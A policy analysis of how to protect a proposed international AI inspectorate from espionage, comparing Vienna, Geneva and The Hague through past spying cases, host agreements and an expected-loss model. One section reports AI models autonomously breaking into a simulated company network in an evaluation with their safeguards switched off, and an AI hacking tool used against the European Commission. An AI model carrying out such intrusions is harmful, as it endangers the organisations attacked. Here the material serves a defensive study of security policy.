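| Listening device at the UN in Geneva, found 2004 | Yes | The UN, during building work | Loss unknown |
| IAEA papers, from 2004 | Unknown | Israel, from stolen files | Iran read them |
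| OSCE network, 2016 | No | The OSCE | Found after entry |
| OPCW wifi, 2018 | Yes | MIVD, with a partner's help | Stopped before any known loss |
| UN networks in Geneva and Vienna, 2019 | No | The UN | 42 servers entered |
| Intern at the criminal court, 2022 | Yes | AIVD, reportedly with the FBI's help | Stopped before he started |
| Criminal court's network, 2023 | No | The court | Found after entry |
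| Criminal court's prosecutors, 2015 to 2024 | Partly | Journalists | Communications reportedly intercepted |
| Criminal court's network, 2025 | No | The court | Found after entry |
| Wifi mapping in The Hague, 2025 | Yes | MIVD | Arrests about a month later |
| Activists at the UN in Geneva, to 2025 | Yes | The activists | Continued for years |
| Antennas in Vienna, to 2026 | Yes | DSN | Three installations removed, others left |

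Six of the twelve operations depended on people or equipment near the target, and four were carried out remotely. The surveillance of the prosecutors used both methods. Nobody has explained publicly how Iran got the IAEA's papers.

Host-country services uncovered four of the operations, all physical, and had or reportedly had foreign help with two. The organisations themselves found five, the four network intrusions and the listening device. Outsiders uncovered the other three, including the two most damaging losses of information, from the IAEA and from the prosecutors' office.

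Only the operation against the OPCW and the attempt to place an intern at the court ended before the spies could have taken anything important. Both were physical operations, which makes sense because a team that has to cross a border, rent a car and park it gives a good security service several chances to notice, while a hacker abroad gives it hardly any. A host with a strong security service is therefore most useful against close-access operations, and the inspectorate's own technicians matter more against remote ones. The difference is smaller than the table suggests, though, because attacks blocked by a firewall aren't announced, so the remote cases that become public are mostly those where the attacker got in.

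Half of the twelve cases happened in The Hague, but that doesn't make it the most dangerous of the three cities. The count is high partly because the criminal court has angered several powerful governments, and partly because the Dutch sometimes publish what other hosts would keep quiet. Such openness is unusual even for the Dutch, and the defence minister said the Netherlands does "not normally do this" when she described the OPCW operation.

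None of the twelve cases in the table includes a staff member shown to have sold an organisation's files, although recruiting such people is a large part of the job of intelligence officers at permanent missions. This is weak evidence that such sales are rare. An employee who copies documents they are allowed to read sets off few alarms, and an organisation that catches one may prefer a quiet resignation to a scandal. In Vienna, prosecutors might also not have had a usable offence to charge. The IAEA leak may have come from a recruited employee.

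This table can include only detected operations, and the chance of detection surely differs between methods. If half of all physical operations came to light but only one in ten remote ones did (these rates are invented), the six physical cases would represent 12 real operations and the four remote cases would represent 40. Most operations would then be remote, even though most of those in the table are physical.

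Detection can also take a very long time. The Iranian papers, which showed that an inspected state had read the inspectors' files in Vienna, became public only in 2022. Anyone comparing host cities before then could have concluded that this had never happened.

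## Whether a neutral or an allied host protects an inspectorate better

The Netherlands, a NATO member, stopped the Russian team beside the OPCW three days after it arrived. In neutral Austria, apparently nobody noticed that Iran was reading the IAEA's documents. Going by those two cases alone, an AI inspectorate should choose an allied country with a strong intelligence service. But China or Russia might refuse to send data to an inspectorate in a NATO country, and neither kind of host can do much about a hacker on another continent.

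### Why a neutral host might get better data

An inspectorate gets much of its information from the states it inspects. If Chinese officials expect their list of data centres to end up in Washington, they will leave the most important ones off it. American officials will do the same if they expect Beijing to read theirs. A neutral host hasn't promised to help either side in a war, so each side has less reason to fear that the host will pass its list to the other.

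The Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA) makes a similar argument about peace talks. In *Switzerland is committed to peace in Ukraine*, it credits Swiss neutrality and mediation skills with bringing American and Ukrainian negotiators to Geneva, which it calls a "secure and neutral setting".

Vienna offers a longer precedent for hosting an inspectorate. The University of Vienna's *Austria and the IAEA* points out that Austria has never had nuclear weapons or joined an alliance with a nuclear-armed member. The United States and the Soviet Union both worked with the IAEA there throughout the Cold War.

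### What Russia says about its hosts and what it does

Russia no longer regards Switzerland as neutral. In August 2022 it rejected a Swiss offer to represent Ukraine's interests in Russia and Russia's in Ukraine, because Switzerland had joined Western sanctions, according to Cyprus Mail's *Russia says Swiss no longer neutral, can't act as go-between with Ukraine* (2022). Two years later Russia's foreign ministry called a planned NATO office in Geneva further evidence of Switzerland's retreat from neutrality, TASS reported.

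Russia's complaints about Austria are similar. In September 2026 the Russian embassy accused Austria of forgetting its neutral status after Foreign Minister Beate Meinl-Reisinger sided with Germany over a drone incident in Leipzig and called for new sanctions (Tyulyubaeva, *Посольство РФ в Вене обвинило Австрию в отказе от нейтралитета*, 2026). A month later the ambassador, Andrey Grozov, said that neutrality had to cover politics and economics as well as military matters (RIA Novosti, *Посол России обвинил Австрию в искажении статуса нейтралитета*, 2026). In December he said he saw no prospect of restoring political dialogue under Austria's current government (Sputnik, *Russia Sees No Prospects for Restoring Dialogue Under Austria's Current Gov't*, 2026).

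Grozov's standard is much stricter than Austria's. The constitutional law of 1955 rules out military alliances and foreign bases but doesn't bar Austria from joining sanctions. Russia's official list of unfriendly states, dating from March 2022, includes Switzerland and every EU member, so Vienna, Geneva and The Hague all fall in the same category.

Russia still uses these cities when it wants something there. In February 2026 its negotiators came to Geneva for talks on Ukraine, although its ambassador said that Switzerland still wasn't neutral and that the city was chosen for logistical reasons (TASS's *Russia still views Switzerland as not neutral*). The OSCE also managed to agree on a budget for 2027 (Vindobona's *Agreement Reached Just Before the Summit*, 2026), which Russia could have blocked because the organization decides by consensus.

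The OPCW's record counts against the argument for a neutral host. It is based in the Netherlands, a NATO member, yet Russia, China and the United States have all joined it. Russia also let OPCW inspectors verify the destruction of its declared chemical weapons, which was completed in 2017. Russia never declared any Novichok, the type of nerve agent that poisoned Sergei Skripal, but it is very unlikely that it would have done so if the OPCW were based in Vienna. The IAEA is based in neutral Austria, and North Korea still expelled its inspectors in 2002 and 2009, while Iran suspended cooperation with it in 2025. States with a secret programme seem to worry more about what inspectors will find than about where the inspectorate is based.

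For an AI inspectorate, the host's role in the dispute over chips may matter more than its military alliances. The Dutch government restricts the Dutch company ASML's exports of chip-making machines to China, and China has protested repeatedly. In autumn 2025 it also took temporary powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, and China responded by blocking exports of the company's chips. China could reasonably object to declaring its AI chips in a country that helps limit its supply of them. Austria and Switzerland play no comparable role, which is probably the best remaining argument for a neutral host.

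### Crypto AG

A neutral government can still have an intelligence service that works closely with one side. The Swiss company Crypto AG sold cipher machines to more than a hundred countries, many of which trusted it partly because it was Swiss. The Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight delegation (GPDel) investigated the company's history in *Fall Crypto AG* (2020).

American intelligence first used the company with its Swedish owner's consent. In 1970 the American services and Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, became its joint owners, and the BND left at the end of 1993. Some of the machines had deliberately weak encryption. Their messages looked secure, but a service that knew the method could feasibly break them.

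The SND, then Switzerland's foreign intelligence service, discovered all this in autumn 1993 and let it continue. It collected technical details and customer lists so that it could read the messages too, and it later got reliable access with American consent. Federal police investigated the company in 1994 and 1995, but the SND told them it had no sign that foreign services were behind the company. The police gave up without establishing who owned it. According to GPDel, no defence minister before the one in office in 2020 learned of the operation.

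The delegation concluded that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for what the company did. It also knew of cases in which the codebreaking had greatly helped Switzerland, and one of its members, Philippe Bauer, called the codebreaking a service to the country, according to Swissinfo. This should worry an inspectorate, because a host's intelligence service that benefits from a foreign operation has good reason to keep quiet about it.

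A similar arrangement would still be legal. As GPDel read the intelligence law in 2020, the FIS may use a Swiss company jointly with a foreign service to gather information about other countries, and the foreign service's part no longer counts as prohibited intelligence. If a Swiss company supplied an inspectorate's encrypted phones, the FIS could argue that the law allowed it to listen, because the calls would contain a lot of information about other countries' data centres. The host agreement ought to forbid such listening. GPDel asked the government to decide how far these joint operations may go and when ministers must hear of them. An inspectorate considering Geneva should ask what the government decided.

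Crypto AG probably never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities, who could test the equipment and influence its design. An inspectorate could protect itself similarly by letting engineers from rival member states, such as the United States and China, examine its equipment together, because rivals are unlikely to all keep quiet about the same back door.

Austria's neutrality didn't deter even friendly countries from spying there. Germany's BND spied on around 2,000 targets in Austria between 1999 and 2006, including international organisations, according to newspaper reports cited in Euronews' *Austria calls on Germany to clarify spying allegations* (2018). Chancellor Sebastian Kurz called the scale "enormous", according to DW's *Austria wants answers on German spying* (2018). By then twelve years had passed, and he could do little except ask Germany for an explanation. In 2004 *The Washington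 Post* reported that the United States had intercepted phone calls between the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, and Iranian diplomats, and was searching them for grounds to remove him.

### What a strong ally offers and what it can take

An allied host probably gets more warnings from its allies, like those that helped the Dutch at the OPCW and, reportedly, at the International Criminal Court. It also has less of a reputation as a mediator to protect, so it can expel intelligence officers more freely. The Dutch government has made this case mainly by expelling Russian officers en masse and being open about the OPCW operation.

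But the host's security service needs many of the same skills to catch spies as it does to spy. To protect an inspectorate, it would learn who works there, which of them are in debt and how the network is laid out. If the inspectorate lets the host's technicians install sensors to detect hackers, those sensors could also copy its messages.

An AI inspectorate might not survive a report that its host had used it to spy. In 1999 *The Washington Post* and *The Boston Globe* reported that American intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspection commission for Iraq, which had its headquarters in New York, to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying and had already stopped cooperating. The commission never returned to Iraq, and the UN replaced it later that year.

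An allied host can also give its partners access to an inspectorate's communications without reading them itself. Dutch law lets the intelligence services, with the minister's approval, give a foreign partner bulk data they haven't yet evaluated. That data could include an inspectorate's emails even if no Dutch official had decided to spy on the inspectorate. The Dutch services' recent caution towards the United States reduces this risk, but a new government could reverse that caution.

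The Crypto AG case shows that a neutral host's intelligence service can share access too. Neutral and allied hosts therefore differ less than their foreign policies suggest, and oversight of the intelligence service may matter more than NATO membership.

### What inviolability does and doesn't prevent

A host agreement normally makes an organisation's premises and archives inviolable, so the host's officials may not enter the building or seize files without consent. The UN's 1946 convention protects the organisation's documents "wherever located". These protections are very effective against open demands. Austrian police searched the offices of their own country's counterintelligence service in 2018, but they couldn't have searched the IAEA's without its consent. Nor could a court send officers to seize a file naming an inspectorate's informant.

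Inviolability does much less against secret methods. It doesn't stop someone from intercepting wifi from a car park or tapping a cable under the street, or an employee from photographing documents with a phone. If the host's agents secretly broke in, they would violate the agreement, but the inspectorate would have to discover the break-in and prove who did it. Even then, it could do little more than complain or go to arbitration.

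The rule can also delay help, because the host's police need the organisation's permission to chase an intruder into the building or examine a hacked server.

### If the thief can work from anywhere

If spies can steal an inspectorate's files remotely, its location matters much less. The best evidence that they can comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 2026) reports the results of the institute's hardest test so far, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network followed many good security practices, and its builders hadn't deliberately left a way in.

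OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra beat the UK's hardest cyber test in all 12 runs without human help, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 and its median time was 15.4 hours (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, failed every time, and no model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended test network until April.

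The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders tried to stop them, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The lack of safeguards makes little difference to the threat from states, which can use models without them, but the lack of defenders matters more. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, reports that on real software and hardware the model solved 39% of the hard challenges and none in the hardest category, called elite.

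Attackers already use AI hacking tools against international bodies. On 22 October 2026, the European Commission detected an attack that reportedly disrupted its payroll, medical reimbursements and translation services for more than ten days (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). The attackers reportedly used ARTEX, a free program that automates hacking with commercial AI models. The Commission found no evidence of a broad breach of staff data, so the case shows disruption, not the theft of secrets. It also shows that a seat in Brussels, where NATO has its headquarters, doesn't keep such attackers out.

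Good defence still helps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in November that the recent AI-assisted attacks it had seen exploited no new weaknesses (Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). But one of its senior officials had warned in September that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders (Martin (2026), *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). One likely reason is that only defenders have to worry about an AI agent shutting down the wrong server.

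### What still takes people on the spot

An inspectorate's obvious response to AI hackers is to take its most sensitive files off the network. If it keeps informants' names on an offline computer in a locked room, a spy has to get someone into that room. Better remote hacking could therefore make the host's police and counterintelligence more important for protecting those files.

| Task | What a distant service can do | What still needs someone nearby |
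|---|---|---|
| Recruiting staff | Find employees with debts and approach them online | Build trust in person and reassure a frightened source |
| Entering buildings | Steal floor plans and door codes | Plant a device or copy files kept offline |
| Intercepting local signals | Hack phones and routers | Pick up wifi and other short-range signals |
| Watching visitors | Hack cameras and read hotel bookings | Follow people and notice who talks to whom indoors |

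Intelligence services can do more of their work remotely than they used to. In May 2025 Western agencies, including the Dutch MIVD, reported that Russia's GRU had hacked cameras near border crossings to track aid to Ukraine, a job that once required observers on site. An AI system could also hold friendly conversations with a hundred employees at once and refer the most promising potential recruits to a human officer.

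Still, the services that are best at remote spying have kept people in these cities. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden show that the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, had a "robust presence" in Vienna, according to The Local's *Germany spied on Austria for NSA* (2015), which cites the journalist Erich Moechel. Those documents are from 2013 or earlier, long before AI agents could hack a network. Russia's rooftop antennas are more recent evidence that a location in the city is still useful for spying.

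### Where the answers part

Supporters of a neutral host believe that rivals will declare more to an inspectorate based there. Past behaviour would be better evidence for this than asking China, Russia and the United States which host cities they would refuse, because their answers would partly be bargaining positions. Russia's relations with all three host countries worsened sharply in 2022, so researchers could compare how completely and quickly it has answered the OPCW in The Hague and the IAEA in Vienna since then. If its cooperation with the OPCW fell much further, neutrality still has some value. A similar comparison for China should start with the Dutch export controls.

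Supporters of an allied host have to show that its intelligence service would stop more theft than it committed or made possible. An inspectorate could test this by storing slightly different versions of an invented document on different systems and watching which version a government reacted to. This would catch only a careless spy, and it might take years. It would be quicker to let an independent body, such as the Dutch CTIVD, search the services' files for the inspectorate's data and report to the inspectorate's head. If the host refused, that would be fairly strong evidence against it.

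How much location matters depends on how many secrets an inspectorate can keep offline and how well defenders can protect the rest. AISI or a similar body could repeat the Zero Energy test with experienced defenders on duty. The inspectorate could then run a trial inspection with its most sensitive files locked in a room at headquarters. If inspectors had to connect to those files from abroad to do their work, and the AI models still beat the defenders, the inspectorate should spend its money on technicians before paying extra for a safer city.

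## Choosing a seat for an AI inspectorate and writing its host agreement

Researchers and governments have proposed several international bodies that could inspect AI development or help check it, but few have suggested a city. Austria has offered Vienna for a UN centre, and China has secured Shanghai for an organisation of its own. Whoever negotiates an inspectorate will probably have to choose between competing bids, as the founders of the OPCW did.

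### What the proposals include

The most detailed plans are draft treaties against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. *Article III* of one such draft, published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference of all member states, a technical secretariat and a council of 15. The council would always include the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and could approve a challenge inspection by a simple majority. The article even gives the council 24 hours to seek consensus on a technical change before it votes, but it doesn't mention where the agency would be based. American, Chinese and Russian delegations would work in the host city.

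*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues, is a similar draft with commentary. It suggests that the main treaty might leave out many details, just as states agreed inspection procedures with the IAEA separately from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Negotiators could also postpone choosing a seat, but they would then have less time to get the host's laws changed before the inspectors arrived.

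*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which uses that draft as its example, points out that who verifies an agreement affects both its political chances and its security. The choice of city also affects both.

Other researchers start from the IAEA. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a plan by Robinson (2025) for the United States and China to negotiate an International Artificial Intelligence Agency, convened by the UN, by 2028. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats inspections as a distant goal, since the IAEA got its model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s. Inspectors might visit only the largest data centres and open randomly chosen racks to check for tampering with the remote monitoring. A body that did only this would hold few secrets, so its location would matter much less.

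The official proposals of 2026 are vaguer about powers. In September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint call, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds, but it doesn't propose a seat. The Dutch prime minister was among the 22 leaders who signed at the launch. No American, Chinese, Russian, Austrian or Swiss leader signed then.

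Austria made its offer at a virtual meeting in October. According to News.at's *Warum ausgerechnet KI-Pionier Geoffrey Hinton Österreichs Plan für Wien unterstützt* (2026), the government wants a UN centre modelled on the IAEA and on the Vienna commission for the nuclear test ban treaty. The centre could help evaluate AI models and develop standards. The government points out that Vienna is one of the UN's four headquarters cities and the only one in the EU. Protection against spying isn't among the reasons reported. The UN hasn't made a decision, and the cost and timetable are open. At the same meeting, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, preferred to start with practical cooperation, such as a pilot scheme for sharing information about serious AI incidents.

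Austria's Green party likes the idea of a Vienna centre. But the country has missed the EU's August 2025 deadline for setting up its own AI supervisory authority by more than a year, as the party's digital spokesman complained in Grüne (2026). The complaint is partisan, but it matters to anyone asked to accept a promise of future Austrian legislation as part of a bid.

China has moved faster. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed a treaty in July to establish the organisation, known as WAICO. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, wrote in August that the UN's AI initiatives couldn't produce binding rules and that no treaty was being discussed. WAICO, by contrast, might be able to adopt binding principles without a new treaty. If it later took on inspections, the inspectorate would be based in Shanghai without member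 states having compared it with other cities.

States may also have little time to compare possible seats, because in November the UN Secretary-General urged them to establish AI safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

### How earlier organisations got their seats

American officials disagreed about where to put the IAEA. The State Department was considering locations by March 1956, according to the US Atomic Energy Commission's *Agenda Planning Session* (1956). The commission wanted the headquarters in the United States, with Geneva as its second choice. A US government paper in the National Security Archive, apparently about the same decision, says that technical facilities favoured Geneva but political factors favoured Vienna. It also says that Austria was campaigning so strongly that opposition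 to Vienna would probably fail.

It is unclear whether anyone considered the risk of spying when choosing Vienna for the IAEA. The University of Vienna's *The Creation of the IAEA* describes the reasons for the choice as under-examined. The agency's first headquarters was the Grand Hotel on the Ringstrasse, according to the University of Vienna, and a hotel seems poorly suited to protecting nuclear secrets.

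Vienna, Geneva and The Hague competed directly to host the OPCW. The Christian Science Monitor's *Anti-Chemical-Weapons Group Seeking a Home*, written while negotiators were still working on the Chemical Weapons Convention, describes the bids. Austria offered to pay for a new building, contribute to a laboratory and provide temporary offices. Its officials also argued that Austria was the most impartial host because it was closer to the East than Switzerland and, unlike the Netherlands, wasn't in NATO. The Swiss stressed their neutrality and experience. The Dutch, who planned a building called the "Peace Tower" and advertised low costs, won despite their NATO membership.

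FAS's *Other Documents Associated with the Convention* lists the headings of the Dutch commitments, which cover immunities, the building, the laboratory, social security and employment, but not spying. The headquarters agreement that followed, OPCW (1997), obliges the Dutch authorities to guard against unauthorised entry and disturbances near the building. In 2018, Russian officers parked a car full of equipment next door, which was neither an unauthorised entry nor a disturbance in the ordinary sense. The Dutch stopped them, although the agreement didn't clearly require it.

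The EU used a more orderly procedure to choose a seat for AMLA, its new anti-money laundering authority. AMLA was the first EU agency set up after court judgments of July 2022 on how the EU chooses agency seats, according to the Council of the EU (2023). Parliament and the Council agreed on criteria in June 2023, before the Commission invited bids in September. Nine cities applied, including Vienna. After public hearings, Parliament and the Council voted together with equal numbers of votes, and Frankfurt won in the first round, according to the European Parliament's *Frankfurt will be the home of the EU Anti-Money Laundering Authority*. The vote took place less than five months after the invitation.

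The European Commission's criteria for AMLA's seat include transport, schools, jobs for spouses, the ability to recruit specialists and geographical balance. Espionage isn't among them, although AMLA handles sensitive financial data. The EU did consider how well each country dealt with money laundering, using public and comparable information, to protect AMLA's reputation. An AI inspectorate could easily adapt this criterion to judge how well each country deals with foreign spies.

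### Listing the assets

A sensible procedure has six steps: list what spies could steal, exclude cities that fail minimum conditions, score the rest, test the scoring weights, negotiate with at least two hosts, and review the result every few years. Listing what spies could steal comes first because a city's weaknesses matter only if they expose something valuable. The periods in this table are rough judgements.

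| Asset | Harm if a spy gets it | How long it must stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Informants' identities | Dismissal, prison or violence | Decades |
| Inspection dates and plans | The site has time to hide evidence | Until the visit |
| Draft findings and questions | The inspected state admits only what inspectors already know | Until the case closes |
| Declarations of chips and data centres | Rivals learn a country's AI capacity | A few years |
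| Technical details of models and their security | Someone copies or steals a model | Until the developer replaces the model |

The planners should also write down who needs each item. If inspectors need a data centre's address but not the name of the person who reported it, the inspectorate can store the two separately.

### Minimum conditions

A high score for schools or office space shouldn't make up for a serious security gap, so an inspectorate needs some conditions that exclude a city outright. There are good reasons for at least these:

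- **Criminal law:** Spying on the inspectorate is a crime, whether or not it harms the host, and reporting violations to the inspectorate is not.
- **Control of missions:** The host can refuse or expel intelligence officers at permanent missions to the inspectorate, and limit the missions' size.
- **Acceptance:** The states with the most advanced AI, above all the United States and China, will send declarations and staff to the city.

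Each of the three cities could fail at least one of these tests today. The Hague has the best espionage law, but China might refuse to send declarations to a country that restricts its access to chip-making machines. Vienna's law would meet the tests only once parliament has adopted the pending bill and clarified the position of informants. Geneva has no offence that clearly covers the inspectorate, and the inspectorate's informants could be imprisoned for economic espionage under Swiss law.

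If no city passes, the members should accept bids conditional on a change in the law by a fixed date. A parliament can amend a criminal code in a year or two, but the Netherlands is unlikely to leave NATO or drop its export controls to win a bid. The inspectorate should not accept confidential files until the promised law is in force. Otherwise the host could gain the prestige of the headquarters and then let the bill stall, as Austria's coalition did for months with its espionage bill.

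Whether states will accept a city is harder to test, because they may object to one only to gain something elsewhere. Before the vote, each state could be invited to sign a separate commitment for each city on the shortlist, promising to declare its data centres to an inspectorate based there. If a state signs for Vienna but not for The Hague, that is stronger evidence of a real objection than a speech about neutrality.

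### Estimating the loss

The members can compare security in the remaining cities by estimating the expected loss from spying:

**Expected loss = the sum, over all channels, of attempts × chance of success × damage per success**

The example below has four channels, or ways of getting information: recruiting staff, close-access operations, spying by the host, and remote intrusion. Only remote intrusion is the same in every city. **All the numbers are invented.** They cover ten years, and damage is measured in arbitrary points, with a typical recruited employee causing 10.

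| Channel | Vienna | Geneva | The Hague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | 25 × 20% × 10 = 50 | 20 × 25% × 10 = 50 | 15 × 10% × 10 = 15 |
| Close access | 10 × 30% × 5 = 15 | 8 × 25% × 5 = 10 | 10 × 10% × 5 = 5 |
| Host spying | 1 × 30% × 20 = 6 | 1 × 50% × 20 = 10 | 2 × 50% × 20 = 20 |
| Remote intrusion | 100 × 5% × 10 = 50 | 100 × 5% × 10 = 50 | 100 × 5% × 10 = 50 |
| **Total** | **121** | **120** | **90** |

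The evidence supports only the direction of the differences between the cities, not their size. The Hague gets low chances for recruitment and close access because the Dutch services have the best record. It gets a high figure for host spying because a capable service could also spy well on its guest. Vienna's figures assume that the espionage bill passes. If it fails and recruitment succeeds 24% of the time instead of 20%, Vienna's total rises to 131.

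The one-point difference between Vienna and Geneva is not meaningful. The Hague's lead is more robust to errors about recruitment, because the chance of successful recruitment there would have to triple to 30% before Geneva caught up.

An average score can also obscure the risk of a disastrous loss. Losing every informant's name once may be worse than losing ten inspection plans, even if the points add up to the same total, so the members should look separately at the worst plausible loss in each city.

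### When the ranking changes

The ranking depends heavily on how much damage a spying host would do. The example gives each successful host operation 20 points, twice as much as a recruited employee. With every other number unchanged, a higher figure eventually puts Vienna first:

| Damage per successful host operation | Order from lowest loss to highest |
|---|---|
| Below 25 | The Hague, Geneva, Vienna |
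| 25 to about 64 | The Hague, Vienna, Geneva |
| About 64 to 80 | Vienna, The Hague, Geneva |
| Above 80 | Vienna, Geneva, The Hague |

A figure above 64 could be reasonable. Someone who thinks a scandal like the one over the UN's weapons inspectors in Iraq would end AI inspections might put the damage at 200 points, and should then prefer Vienna on these numbers.

But the host agreement can change the result. If independent checks on the Dutch services halved their chance of successfully spying on the inspectorate, The Hague would stay ahead of Vienna until the damage reached 225 points. A government that wants to host the inspectorate therefore has good reason to accept such checks.

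Remote intrusion adds the same expected loss to every city, so it doesn't change the cities' ranking, but the larger that loss is, the less the choice of city matters. With remote intrusion at 50 points, The Hague's expected loss is 25% lower than Geneva's. If better hacking tools raised remote losses tenfold, the difference would be about 5%, and a million euros would probably do more good spent on the inspectorate's computer department than on basing it in a safer city.

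The members then have to weigh security against the other criteria. Suppose The Hague scores 8 out of 10 for security and 5 for other states' willingness to share data, while Vienna scores 5 and 7 (also invented). The Hague wins only if security gets more than 40% of the weight. If half the members would give it 30% and the other half 50%, their disagreement changes which city wins, and they should argue about it openly. They should also settle the weights before they see the bids, because a government that already has a favourite can easily find weights that make that city win.

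### A fourth city, or two sites

A city with little history of espionage may at first have a lower, and therefore better, score than Vienna or Geneva. Suppose it starts with 12 recruitment attempts in ten years, and its inexperienced security service lets 30% of them succeed. Those successes add 36 points. Close access adds 12, host spying adds 6 and remote intrusion adds the usual 50, for a total of 104.

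The advantage probably won't last, because foreign officers will follow the inspectorate. If the number of attempts rises to 20 once the member states open their missions, the total becomes 128, the worst of the four. A new city is therefore a good choice mainly if its service can learn quickly or the host strictly limits the missions' size from the start.

Kenya or Singapore could make a serious bid. Both countries' leaders signed the September call, and Nairobi already has a UN headquarters office. Shanghai and New York would probably fail the acceptance condition, because China and the United States have the most to hide from each other.

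The members could also split the inspectorate. Delegates might meet in Geneva, while the sensitive records and the analysts who use them are in a small town in another country. If this cuts the value of what spies can steal in the meeting hall by four-fifths, the local loss in Geneva falls from 70 points to 14. The records site might add 21, and the connection between the sites might raise remote losses from 50 to 60. The total would be 95, compared with 120 for a single site in Geneva and 90 for one in The Hague.

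So a split is most useful when politics forces the members to choose a risky city. In this example, it stops being worthwhile if remote losses reach 85 points, which could happen if staff constantly send files between the sites. Delegates will ask to read inspection reports where they meet, and every exception made for them moves secrets back into the hub. A growing number of report copies at the meeting hall would be the clearest sign that the split was failing.

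A records site abroad also needs its own host agreement and a review of that country's law. Keeping both sites in one country is simpler. The OPCW agreement defines the headquarters to include laboratories, equipment stores and conference facilities, whoever owns them. With a similar definition, one treaty could protect both a meeting hall in The Hague and a records site in a smaller Dutch town.

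### Terms of the host agreement

The inspectorate should negotiate with two cities until one has signed, because the host has much less reason to make concessions after it has won the seat. The OPCW's host agreement is a useful starting text, but its clauses need changes to deal with spies.

**Criminal protection.** The host should promise to keep in force an offence that covers spying on the inspectorate, its staff, delegates and visitors, including spying for companies. The agreement should also protect informants from prosecution. The agreement can't replace a criminal statute, so the inspectorate must check the wording of the law. This protection fails if prosecutors never use the law or a later parliament weakens it. To notice this, the inspectorate should compare the number of cases it reports each year with the number prosecutors open.

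**Immunity of staff.** The OPCW's Director-General and its senior officials, from grade P-5 upwards, have diplomatic immunity. If one of them sold files, the Dutch could not put that person on trial until the organisation waived immunity. An AI inspectorate should give full immunity to its head and perhaps a few deputies, and give everyone else immunity only for their official acts. The head should have to answer a request for a waiver within a few days. The obvious risk is delay, especially if the suspect's government is a large contributor, so the inspectorate should tell its members how many requests it received and how long each took.

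**Fast consultation on expulsions.** Before removing an officer from a permanent mission, the host should have to tell the head of the inspectorate, who might have 48 hours to object, but the host would make the final decision. This protects delegates against expulsion for their official work without letting the inspectorate delay action against a spy. The arrangement fails if someone warns the officer or the host delays acting on its evidence. An officer who suddenly leaves during the 48 hours may have been warned. To help the inspectorate detect delays, the host should have to disclose after each expulsion when it first suspected the officer.

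The Dutch foreign ministry has to designate a contact office for the OPCW agreement. An inspectorate also needs a named liaison in the counterintelligence service who answers at night and can tell it about a leak before the host is ready to act. Egisto Ott's case in Austria shows the danger of relying on one person, so the inspectorate should have two liaisons, preferably from different services. An unannounced exercise once a year would show whether they respond. If diplomats repeatedly learn of reports that only one liaison has seen, the inspectorate should stop using that liaison and tell the other one.

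**Limits on the host.** The OPCW has to notify the Dutch government of its officials' appointments, arrivals and departures, and of their family members and domestic employees. The government needs this information for identity cards, but an intelligence service could use it to look for recruits. The inspectorate's agreement should let only the host's protocol department use such information. It should also forbid the host to intercept the inspectorate's communications or give them to foreign services, and let an independent body search the files of the host's intelligence services for violations. Without these searches, secret violations would stay hidden until someone leaked them. If the host denies that body access, the inspectorate should assume the limits have failed.

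The OPCW's host agreement requires that its Director-General be consulted about underground work in the headquarters. The equivalent clause for an AI inspectorate should also cover cables in nearby streets and require the police to act against interception from cars, rooftops and neighbouring buildings. Regular radio scans and cable inspections would give some warning if this protection failed, but a device that only receives signals is hard to find.

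**Review and exit.** The OPCW and the Netherlands can amend or end their host agreement at any time, but only if both agree. An AI inspectorate's agreement should require a review every five years and let the inspectorate move its records abroad without the host's consent. That right gives the inspectorate little leverage if the host knows that moving is impractical, so the inspectorate should keep a second site ready and practise a move. A failed exercise would show that the inspectorate could not carry out a threat to leave.

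The OPCW's host agreement with the Netherlands entitles it to any better terms the Dutch later grant another international organisation. Strong protection for an AI inspectorate in The Hague would therefore probably benefit chemical weapons inspectors too. It could also make the Dutch more cautious, since they might have to extend any concession to several organisations.

### Measures inside the inspectorate

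The host can't do everything. Four internal measures matter particularly in a city full of intelligence officers:

| Measure | Reason | How it fails | How the failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting seconded staff | Governments choose the people they lend | A government vouches for its own spy | Someone opens files unrelated to their work |
| Meeting informants outside the city | Officers in a hub notice who visits | Phones or bookings reveal the trip | Police question informants soon after meetings |
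| Keeping few identities | A thief can't take a name that isn't on file | Details in a report point to its author | A company suddenly questions the few employees who knew those details |
| Encryption that resists quantum computers | Spies can store messages and read them later | An old device still uses weak encryption | A regular scan finds the device, but stolen messages may never come to light |

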